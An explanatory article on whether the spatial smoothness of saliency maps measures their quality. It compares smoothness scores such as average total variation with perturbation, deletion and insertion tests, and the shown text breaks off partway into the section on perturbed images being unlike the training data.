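# Whether smoothness can measure the quality of feature attributions

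## Attribution maps and what makes one smooth

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, that measure how much each feature contributed to a neural network's output. When the input is a photograph, the features are its pixels, so the scores form an image of the same size, also called a saliency map. These maps are needed because an image classifier returns a label without a reason, and nobody can work out the reason by reading its millions of parameters. A map at least narrows the search. If a network predicts a disease from a scan, for example, the map can show a doctor which part of the scan raised the prediction.

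Many of these maps are hard to read. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the simplest kind as noisy. Bright pixels are scattered over the background as well as the object, like static on a television screen. Some methods exist largely to produce smoother maps. Researchers disagree about whether a smoother map is also more accurate, and so about whether smoothness can measure quality.

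### How to compute a map

A network that sorts images into the thousand classes of the ImageNet data set computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. For an image $x$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, the score of class $c$ is $S_c(x)$. An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to one class's score, so a photograph of a monkey with a spoon has one map for "monkey" and another for "spoon".

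If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the job would be easy, because the size of the weight $w_i$ would measure how much pixel $i$ matters. Deep networks are not like that. But as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noted, a weighted sum does approximate the score for images very close to $x$, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Those derivatives are the raw gradient:

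$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every input value. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

The raw gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and for that reason it can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, although with $x = 0$ the output would have been 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects the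 derivatives along the straight path to the input from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with 0 as the baseline, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the factor in front, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The axiom of completeness requires this match for every input.

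The usual baseline for images is a black picture, so a pixel that is already black has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, regardless of how the network used it. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, found that IG maps with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, went after the noise directly. Their method adds random noise to the image, computes the map of the noisy copy, does this $n$ times and averages the results:

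$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values generally worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. The $M_c$ in the formula can be the raw gradient, IG or another gradient-based map.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that computes its map at a late layer of the network. The method weights each of that layer's grids of activations by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks, and interpolation then enlarges it to the size of the image.

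### Different maps for one prediction

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog guarding a book. The VGG-16 network classified the photograph as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent. The raw-gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while the Grad-CAM map highlights only the area of the book. Depending on the method, a reader could reach opposite conclusions about whether the network relied on the dog.

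Such disagreement is common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also computed maps for 1,449 photographs with the ResNet-18 network and compared how different methods ranked the pixels. The rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

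That figure needs some care because ranking every pixel is a strict test. Two maps can favour the same object and still order its thousands of pixels differently. When Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of the image, the correlation was 0.90, though the two methods also work in similar ways. IG also multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which SmoothGrad on raw gradients does not. In the same team's tests on tables of personal data, the raw gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, so the multiplication may explain much of the gap.

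Two maps can disagree and still both be correct about the quantities they measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method rests on choices, such as the baseline or the path, and that its scores are meaningful only relative to those choices. For example, the raw gradient concerns a tiny change to this photograph, while IG concerns the difference between this photograph and a black one. But someone deciding whether to trust the network still has to pick a map and wants a reason for the choice.

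The obvious way to judge a map is to compare it with the true contributions, but those are usually unknown. We can write them down for the weighted sum above, but not for a deep network on real photographs, as both Smilkov and colleagues and the chapter *Saliency Maps* acknowledge. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to check whether methods attribute correctly, which leaves open how far the results carry over to photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the network. For example, a map that highlights the book might be a bad map, or an accurate map of a network that had learned something odd about books.

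### Three things called smoothness

*Spatial smoothness* is how little the scores of neighbouring pixels differ within one map. Computing it requires only the map, not the network. Goh and colleagues measure it with the average total variation. The dispute about quality concerns this ordinary sense of smoothness.

*Stability* is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, so it takes at least two inputs to measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) to compare the change in the map with the change in the input, for inputs close to $x$. As a worst case over those neighbours $z$, this gives

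$$\max_{z \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert M(x) - M(z) \rVert}{\lVert x - z \rVert}$$

Raw gradients can be far from smooth. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a short way in a random direction, so little that a person could not tell the last image from the first. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) that the ratio above cannot exceed the function's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, so halving the noise doubles the bound.

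*Smoothness of the network function* concerns whether $S_c$ itself has sharp bends. A ReLU network has many, because its function consists of linear pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece and can jump at a crease. A smoother function makes stable maps easier to get. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, although their condition limits how fast the output changes, not how sharply it bends. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) cautions that measures of stability assume a smooth model. If the network itself changes abruptly at some point, a map that stays the same there may be wrong.

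Two toy networks with four pixels in a row show that these properties need not occur together. The first computes $x_1 + x_3$, so its raw gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0) for every image. The function has no bends and the map is perfectly stable, but every pixel's attribution differs from its neighbours'. SmoothGrad changes nothing, because it averages identical maps. The second network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, with pixel values that can be negative. Its raw gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1) when the sum is positive and (0, 0, 0, 0) when it is negative. Both maps are as spatially smooth as possible, but a tiny change to an image whose sum is near zero can switch one map to the other.

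The name SmoothGrad can lead readers to confuse smoothness across inputs with smoothness across pixels. The method averages over inputs, and no term in its formula compares a pixel with its neighbour. Its maps usually look smoother from pixel to pixel as well, but this is an observation about real networks and doesn't follow from the formula. Smilkov and colleagues treated the two kinds of smoothness separately in their suggestions for later work. They proposed a training penalty on the size of the derivatives to make the score function smoother, and a separate penalty on differences between neighbouring derivatives to make the maps spatially coherent.

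*Sparsity* is a separate property, the degree to which the total score is concentrated on a few features. Here are three maps of eight pixels in a row, each with a total score of 8.

| Map | Scores | Sum of differences between neighbours | Share of the total in the two highest pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 25% |
| One patch | 0 0 0 4 4 0 0 0 | 8 | 100% |
| Scattered | 0 4 0 0 0 0 4 0 | 16 | 100% |

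The uniform map is perfectly smooth but not sparse, and it doesn't single out any feature. The scattered map is sparse but not smooth. The patch is exactly as sparse as the scattered map with half the variation, and it is probably what most people mean by a clean map. A smoothness score alone would rank the uniform map above the patch.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of these properties is the same as accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. For a map, that means how well the scores reflect what the network used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The Grad-CAM map of the greyhound is implausible because a book is not evidence of a dog,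 but it could still be faithful if the network responded to the book.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite combination, an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model works. They imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also hold that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Yet practitioners rely heavily on inspection. When Krishna and colleagues asked users of these methods why they had preferred one of two conflicting explanations, a better match with intuition was among the most common reasons, at 32 percent.

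Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as pass or fail, but that still requires a way to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

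Spatial smoothness is an appealing proxy for the quality of an attribution map because it is easy to compute and requires only the map. The question is whether it measures quality, and above all whether smoother maps tend to be more faithful. Goh and colleagues treat smoothness as a second measure of quality, alongside a perturbation test. This test replaces the highest-scored regions of the image one after another and records the drop in the network's output as a perturbation curve. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust such experiments and judge a method by axioms, conditions that they think any attribution must satisfy. Others judge maps by what people can do with them. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, tested whether untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one from the maps.

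## The case for smoothness as a measure of quality

Goh and colleagues turned to smoothness because they thought neither axioms nor visual inspection could settle which of two attribution maps is better. They replied to Sundararajan and colleagues, who rely on axioms, that a set of axioms might be incomplete, so a method could satisfy every axiom and still lack something that matters. They added that measurement often fits the goals of a data-driven science.

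They also had doubts about judging the maps by eye. They wrote that people intuitively favor simplicity, while a deep network may have more parameters than its task needs and behave in complicated ways. Someone who picks the map that looks right may therefore pick one that is too simple. They wanted quantitative measures, so they added average total variation (ATV), a measure of noise, to the perturbation test. They never present smoothness as sufficient by itself.

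If people overrate simple maps, a score that rewards simple maps could repeat their mistake. The best reply is that the score is used alongside the perturbation test. A smooth map that has nothing to do with the network should do badly on that test, so smoothness only has to distinguish between maps that have already done well on it.

In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) tried several gradient-based methods on a network that detects faked videos and kept SmoothGrad, which did best on a deletion test. Only then did they score how its maps look, because they thought a faithful map could still be too noisy for a person to learn anything from. Goh and colleagues report their two numbers side by side and give no rule for weighing them against each other.

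### From a map to a number

Goh and colleagues first take the absolute value of every score, so that evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. As a side effect, adjacent pixels with scores of +1 and −1 count as equal, although they push the output in opposite directions.

They then clip the map by lowering every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile, which affects about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 map. Finally, they rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescaling is needed because dividing every value by ten would otherwise make a map measure as ten times smoother. If the map weren't clipped first, one extreme pixel could set the top of the scale and push all the other values towards zero, making them look smooth.

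For the rescaled map $S$, with height $h$ and width $w$, the average total variation is

$$ATV(S) = \frac{1}{h\,w} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} |S_i - S_j|$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ contains every pair of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically.

A map of 4 by 4 pixels has 24 neighbouring pairs, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. If the pixels in the left half score 1 and those in the right half score 0, only the four pairs that straddle the middle differ, so the ATV is 4/16 = 0.25. If the ones and zeros alternate like a checkerboard, all 24 pairs differ and the ATV is 24/16 = 1.5. A checkerboard on a 224 by 224 map would reach 1.99, because a smaller share of the pixels lie on the border. Random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give about 0.66 on a map of that size.

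Absolute differences penalize a sharp edge no more than a gradual one, and add a further penalty only when scores go up and down repeatedly. For example, the rows 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 both have a total variation of 1. With squared differences the second row would get only ⅓, so a method could improve its score by blurring the outline of every object. Absolute differences therefore suit photographs, where we would expect a good map to change abruptly at the edge of an object.

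The ATV at full size compares only direct neighbours, so it is most sensitive to grain one pixel wide. A map can also be blotchy at a larger scale. To measure this coarser variation, Goh and colleagues shrink the map by a factor of 1.5, smooth it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, and repeat until the map is smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. A map of 224 by 224 pixels shrinks to sides of about 149, 100, 66, 44 and 30 pixels. They compute the ATV at every size and average it over all images. The AUTVC is the area under the resulting curve.

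A simpler way of shrinking the map shows the effect of the coarser scales. Each block of 2 by 2 pixels in the small map is replaced with its average, and smoothness is measured by the area under the line that joins the ATV values before and after shrinking. The table also includes a third map, a checkerboard whose squares are 2 by 2 pixels.

| Map of 4 by 4 pixels | ATV at full size | ATV after averaging | Area |
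|---|---|---|---|
| Ones in the left half | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The fine checkerboard averages out to a uniform grey. The coarse checkerboard looks fairly smooth at full size, but after averaging it has the maximum variation for its size. By area, the two are equally rough, and both are twice as rough as the half-and-half map.

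The half-and-half map's ATV doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, although its picture hasn't changed. This comes from dividing by the number of pixels. A straight edge across a map of $n$ by $n$ pixels crosses $n$ pairs, so it contributes $n/n^2 = 1/n$, which grows as the map shrinks. Scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same size.

### Other measures of visual complexity

The idea that a good map should be a simple picture is older than this measure. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wrote that a map should be as sparse and non-random as possible, and should highlight only the relevant parts of the image. Their main test was perturbation, but they also measured the map's complexity as an auxiliary criterion, using the entropy of its grey levels and the size of the compressed image file. Samek and Binder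 were later among Goh's co-authors.

The study compared raw gradients with two other methods. Deconvolution sends the network's output backwards through its layers to form a pattern of pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but divides the class score among the neurons of each layer so that the total stays the same. On 5,040 ImageNet photographs, the average map was 177 kilobytes as a PNG file for raw gradients, 164 for deconvolution and 154 for LRP. As JPEG files, the averages were 22, 18 and 13 kilobytes. The methods ranked in the same order on two collections of scene photographs and in the perturbation test. But three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so one match is weak evidence that simpler maps are more faithful in general.

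Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define complexity by another entropy. If $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, its share of the total is $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, and the complexity of the map is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Complexity is zero when one feature has the whole score and highest when all features have equal scores. The paper lists low complexity as one of three desirable properties of an explanation, along with high faithfulness and low sensitivity to small changes in the input. It calls an explanation function "smoother" when it is more stable, meaning less sensitive to those changes.

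Baldassarre and colleagues scored their maps by total variation, much as Goh and colleagues did, except that they also counted adjacent video frames as neighbours and used maps that sum to 1. They measured two related properties separately. They used the Gini index for sparsity, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. To measure locality, they treated the map as a cloud of points and computed the determinant of its covariance matrix, which is small when the cloud is compact.

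In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) estimate the noise in an attribution map with tools from photography. They pass a filter over the map that, in each patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies the centre by 4 and the four sides by −2, and adds the corners. The result is zero if the patch changes only from left to right or only from top to bottom, so a vertical or horizontal edge does not count as noise. They square the results, average them and divide by 36 to get a noise variance, then report its negative logarithm as LINV-C, so higher values mean a cleaner map. A second estimator, LINV-P, separates structure from noise statistically and gives very similar results.

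These definitions give different results on the 4 by 4 maps. The last column is for a map in which every pixel has the same score.

| Measure | Left half | Checkerboard | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATV (lower is smoother) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Noise variance in LINV-C (lower is cleaner) | 0 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Locality (lower is more compact) | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| Entropy of grey levels, in bits (lower is simpler) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
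| Entropy of shares (lower is simpler) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both entropies and the Gini index have the same value for the half-and-half map as for the checkerboard, because they depend on which scores occur and not on where the pixels lie. Myana and colleagues make the same point by shuffling the pixels of a map until it looks like salt-and-pepper noise, which leaves all three measures unchanged.

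The uniform map also has the lowest possible entropy of grey levels but the highest possible entropy of shares. The entropy of grey levels is low when the map contains few different values, and the uniform map has only one. The entropy of shares is low when a few pixels hold most of the score, but in the uniform map every pixel holds the same share. A report of "low entropy" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the formula.

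File size depends on position, but it tracks predictability more than smoothness. A checkerboard is so regular that a PNG file can store it in very little space, although its ATV is as high as possible. Myana and colleagues add that a JPEG file grows with any fine detail, random or not. A map with crisp outlines may compress worse than a blurred map without being noisier.

These differences also appear on real maps, where whether SmoothGrad makes maps simpler depends on the measure. Myana and colleagues compared six methods on six networks. On every network the SmoothGrad maps were the least sparse by the Gini index and compressed worst as JPEG files, but by LINV-C they were cleaner than the IG maps. An example from Bhatt and colleagues suggests why averaging could make maps less sparse. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each put their whole score on one of two features, so each has the lowest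 possible complexity. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest. SmoothGrad averages many maps, and when their peaks lie in different places, the result is more spread out than any one of them.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) takes the photograph into account as well. Its Edge Alignment Score finds every place where the map changes, looks up how strong the edge in the photograph is at that place, and averages these strengths with more weight on the larger changes:

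$$EAS = \frac{\sum_{u,v} s_{u,v}\, e_{u,v}}{\sum_{u,v} s_{u,v}}$$

Here $s_{u,v}$ is the amount of change in the map at position $(u,v)$, and $e_{u,v}$ is the strength of the edge in the photograph. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A map that changes mainly at the outline of a dog gets a high score, while a map that varies across a clear sky gets a low one. This fixes a weakness of ATV, which penalizes a jump at the dog's outline as much as a jump in the sky. But the formula has no term for the network, so a high score shows only that the map agrees with the photograph.

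### Reasons to prefer a smooth map

One argument for smoothness rests on the intuition that neighbouring pixels should have a similar impact on the output of an image model. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) start from this intuition in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Two adjacent pixels of a dog's fur, for example, usually show the same surface in the same light. If an attribution map gives one of them a high score and the other almost none, the difference is hard to justify from the photograph.

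The intuition that good maps are smooth assumes a sensible classifier, and a given network may not be one. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that complex models can rely on texture details and high-frequency patterns that people cannot easily see. They expect smoother maps from a detector that looks at misaligned teeth or non-round pupils. Samek and colleagues warn that the evidence for a class need not sit in one place, and that in cluttered scenes it can be almost everywhere. A rough map is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it might be correct if the network relies on fine texture or scattered evidence.

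The argument from legibility is more secure, because it does not require smoother maps to be more accurate. If two maps are equally faithful, the more legible one is more useful to a reader. Goh and colleagues complain that noise makes IG maps hard to interpret, and Baldassarre and colleagues hold that maps which vary excessively between neighbouring pixels or frames are not meaningful to people. Bhatt and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too complex for its user, because people cannot process much information at once.

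There is little direct evidence that total variation measures legibility. Baldassarre and colleagues asked 34 people to rate four ways of presenting the same heatmap for ten videos, from 0 (no help in detecting the fake) to 5. One was the heatmap itself after clipping and smoothing. The others drew an ellipse around the main area, marked separate blobs, or coloured whole parts of the face, such as the mouth. People preferred the more structured displays, and liked whole facial parts best. But all four displays were already simplified, so participants did not compare a smooth map with a rough one. They also rated how helpful each display felt, not how many fakes they caught with it. Baldassarre and colleagues call for an extensive study of how their scores relate to human preference, and describe the scores as a repeatable benchmark that should not replace human judgement.

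A practical argument for smoothness is that it takes less computation to measure. The perturbation test of Goh and colleagues replaces 30 regions of each image and tries 50 random replacements for each region, so scoring a single map takes 1,500 runs of the network. The AUTVC requires only subtraction and blurring, with no runs of the network. They found it much faster to compute, which mattered when they tuned their own method. For every image, they searched for the noise level that gave the best score, in up to 20 rounds, and each round needed at least one new map and a new score. They ran the search once with the perturbation score as the target and once with the AUTVC. However, after a search has picked the noise level with the lowest AUTVC, a low AUTVC is no longer independent evidence that the map is good.

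Myana and colleagues argue that a noise score can stand in for a test of stability, because noisy maps and unstable maps both result from irregular gradients. Testing stability directly takes much more computation, since it requires a new map for every small change to the image. With 100 images, 50 changes to each and 200 steps for each map, this takes a million passes through the network. Across 36 combinations of network and method, their noise scores ranked the combinations in almost the same order as two standard measures of stability, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

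Much of that agreement may come from the size of the scores. LINV has no rescaling step like the one Goh and colleagues use. If a method produced the same picture with every score 1,000 times smaller, its LINV would rise by 6. The two stability measures also improve when all the scores shrink, because they record the absolute change in the map. A third stability measure divides by the size of the map, and the correlation with it was only 0.52 to 0.55. That correlation fell to between 0.17 and 0.23 when Myana and colleagues left out their own method. They attribute the weaker agreement to the difference in scaling. The weaker agreement also makes a noise score a doubtful substitute for a stability test that corrects for scale.

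Myana and colleagues call their scores a new dimension in the evaluation of attributions and say that earlier work mostly judged noise by eye, although Goh and colleagues had published a noise score in 2020. Both groups agree on what such a score can do. Myana and colleagues state that less noise does not guarantee a faithful map, and they recommend reporting the noise score together with tests of faithfulness and location.

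### Training a network to have smooth maps

So far the network has been fixed and only the map could vary. Erion and colleagues changed the network instead. They added a penalty for rough maps to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the data $X$ with labels $y$, $\Phi$ is the set of attribution maps, $\Omega$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. They call the penalty an attribution prior because it expresses a belief, held before seeing the maps, about how they should look. For images, $\Omega$ is the total variation, the sum of absolute differences between adjacent pixels in the maps.

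The maps came from expected gradients, their own variant of IG, which averages over many baselines drawn from the training images instead of using one black baseline. Training with ordinary IG would need hundreds of extra gradient computations at each step. Expected gradients can work with only one, using a single random baseline and a single random point on the path for each image, because the errors average out over many steps.

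Erion and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose the one with the smoothest maps among those that kept test accuracy within 10 percent of the ordinary network's, and trained five penalised and five ordinary networks. The new maps were visibly smoother and seemed more concentrated on the object. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 93 to 85 percent, so the error rate roughly doubled. But when they added heavy random noise to the test images, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as the ordinary ones. When they limited the loss of accuracy to 1 percent, the gain in robustness was modest but still significant.

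Smoothness was useful here only for one kind of attribution map. Penalising the total variation of raw gradients did not produce the same robustness.

This is good evidence that the smoothness of a map can reflect how easily noise disrupts a network. But it comes from comparing two networks, while the usual dispute is about two maps of the same network. Erion and colleagues stress this difference. Smoothing a map afterwards does not change the model's behaviour, and they caution that the smoothed map may not be faithful to the model.

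Baldassarre and colleagues tested whether training for smoothness also puts the scores in the right place, using videos in which only the eyes, the nose or the mouth was fake, so they knew what a faithful map of a good detector should highlight. They penalized the total variation of the network's internal activations, not of the map itself. The penalty made the maps more compact (the locality measure fell from 814 to 726) and slightly sparser (the Gini index rose from 75 to 77 percent), and more of the 100 highest-scoring pixels fell inside the faked region. Detection got a little worse, with the area under the ROC curve (100 for a perfect detector, 50 for guessing) falling from 89.0 to 87.4 on videos like those in training and from 80.2 to 75.8 on a different collection.

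Baldassarre and colleagues also tried blurring the training videos, which might be expected to give smoother maps. This did not consistently improve the maps, and it cut detection from 89.0 to 81.8. Replacing the network with a vision transformer gave maps that were smoother, sparser and better placed, and raised detection to 96.4. They attribute part of the improvement in the maps to the transformer being a better detector. Smoothness and correct placement therefore improved together, but this comparison cannot show that one caused the other.

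The more recent *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) smooths the network's internal feature maps during training and combines this with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. It evaluates the resulting saliency maps by the Gini index, stability, and ROAD (a test that removes high-scoring features and corrects for a bias in the removal), rather than by smoothness.

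### Data without neighbours

Total variation is defined only where we know which features are neighbours. Pixels in a photograph have neighbours on a grid, and pixels in a video also have neighbours in the frames before and after.

The columns of a table have no inherent order. Suppose an explanation of a model that predicts illness gives scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 to age, blood pressure, height and postcode. The absolute differences between adjacent columns add up to 3. Moving height between age and blood pressure changes the sequence to 3, 0, 3, 0 and the sum to 9. The explanation is the same, so the increase reflects only the order of the columns.

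Erion and colleagues ran into this limit and used a different penalty for each kind of data. For gene activity they took a graph that links genes with related functions, and penalised differences between linked genes:

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{i,j}\, (\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average absolute score of gene $i$ and $W_{i,j}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$. The graph replaces the pixel grid, but it comes from biological research and may be incomplete or wrong, while nobody disputes which pixels are adjacent. For patient records, where they wanted the model to rely on few features, they rewarded a high Gini index instead of smoothness.

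Text is somewhere in between. Words have a definite order, so total variation along a sentence is easy to compute, but adjacent words often have very different functions. In "the film was not at all good", the verdict depends mainly on "not" and "good", which are separated by two less important words. An accurate attribution map would probably have two separate peaks, and a method that evened them out would score better on smoothness even though its explanation was less accurate.

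## The case for perturbation tests

Perturbation tests, unlike smoothness scores, check an attribution map against the network. They are based on the view that a map is good if removing the features it marks changes the network's output more than removing any other features would.

Perturbation tests can reject maps that other standards accept. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several proposed axioms. It is also perfectly smooth. But equal scores give no order in which to remove the pixels, so we would expect the uniform map to do no better than chance.

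The test also makes no assumption about which parts of the image the network should use. Some researchers score a map by how well it matches an outline of the object. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, argue against this because a network may rely on the background, and a map should then reveal this flaw. If the network had used the book to recognise the greyhound, covering the book would lower the "greyhound" output, and the map that highlights the book would get the better score.

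### The procedure

Goh and colleagues followed a test designed by Samek and colleagues, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They slid a window of 15 by 15 pixels over each attribution map, averaged the absolute scores inside it, and listed the 30 highest-scoring windows that did not overlap. Together these windows cover 6,750 pixels, about 13 percent of the image.

Goh and colleagues then replace the pixels in the top window with random values. Any one random patch could raise or lower the output by chance, so they try 50 patches and record the average output. They keep the patch that gave the median output and move on to the next window, so the changes accumulate over the 30 steps. Finally, they divide every output by the output for the intact image, average the curves over all images, and compute the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC). A lower area is better because it means the output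 fell early.

Here is an example with only three regions.

| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with map A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Output with map B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area for map A is 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.5, and for map B it is 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 2.2. (Goh and colleagues use Simpson's rule, which fits curves instead of straight lines.) Both outputs end at 0.2, and the two maps may have the same top three regions. Map A scores better because it ranks the most important region first.

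Tomsett and colleagues instead measure the area over the curve, computed as the average drop from the starting output. A higher score is now better, so map A, at 0.475, still ranks above map B, at 0.3.

On real photographs the differences are smaller. If the 30 replacements had no effect, the area would be about 30. On the DenseNet121 network, IG with a black baseline scored 23.63, which means the output stayed at roughly 79 percent of its original value on average. Goh and colleagues' own method, SmoothTaylor, multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy of the image by the difference between the image and the copy, then averages the results. Its best score at a fixed noise level was 21.13, or roughly 70 percent of the original output.

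Samek and colleagues also proposed running the test in reverse, removing the least relevant regions first. The output should then stay high until almost all the regions are gone. They suggested measuring the area between the two curves, which should be large for a good map. However, they noted that this area also depends on how good the network is and on how well the replacement removes information without adding false structure.

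### Insertion and deletion

Many studies use two closely related tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, usually by setting them to black, until none are left. Insertion starts from a black or heavily blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

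The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "dog" if it detects ears and a muzzle together, or a tail and paws together, and 0 otherwise. The table compares two maps that rank these four parts differently.

| Order in the map | Output during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
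| Ears, muzzle, tail, paws | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| Ears, tail, muzzle, paws | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |

The map that ranks the ears and muzzle first scores best on insertion, because those two parts are enough for the network to detect a dog. It scores worse on deletion, because the tail and paws are also enough, and they remain after the ears and muzzle are removed. The network would stop detecting the dog sooner if one part were removed from each pair.

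Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that deletion and insertion tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that a set of highlighted features is ambiguous. It can mean that the prediction depends on these features, which deletion tests check, or that these features are enough to support the prediction, which insertion tests check.

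### Images unlike the training data

An image with regions blacked out or replaced with noise is unlike anything in the training data. When the network's output falls, the cause may be the altered region's unfamiliar appearance rather than the loss of what was there. This is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues distrust all such experiments.

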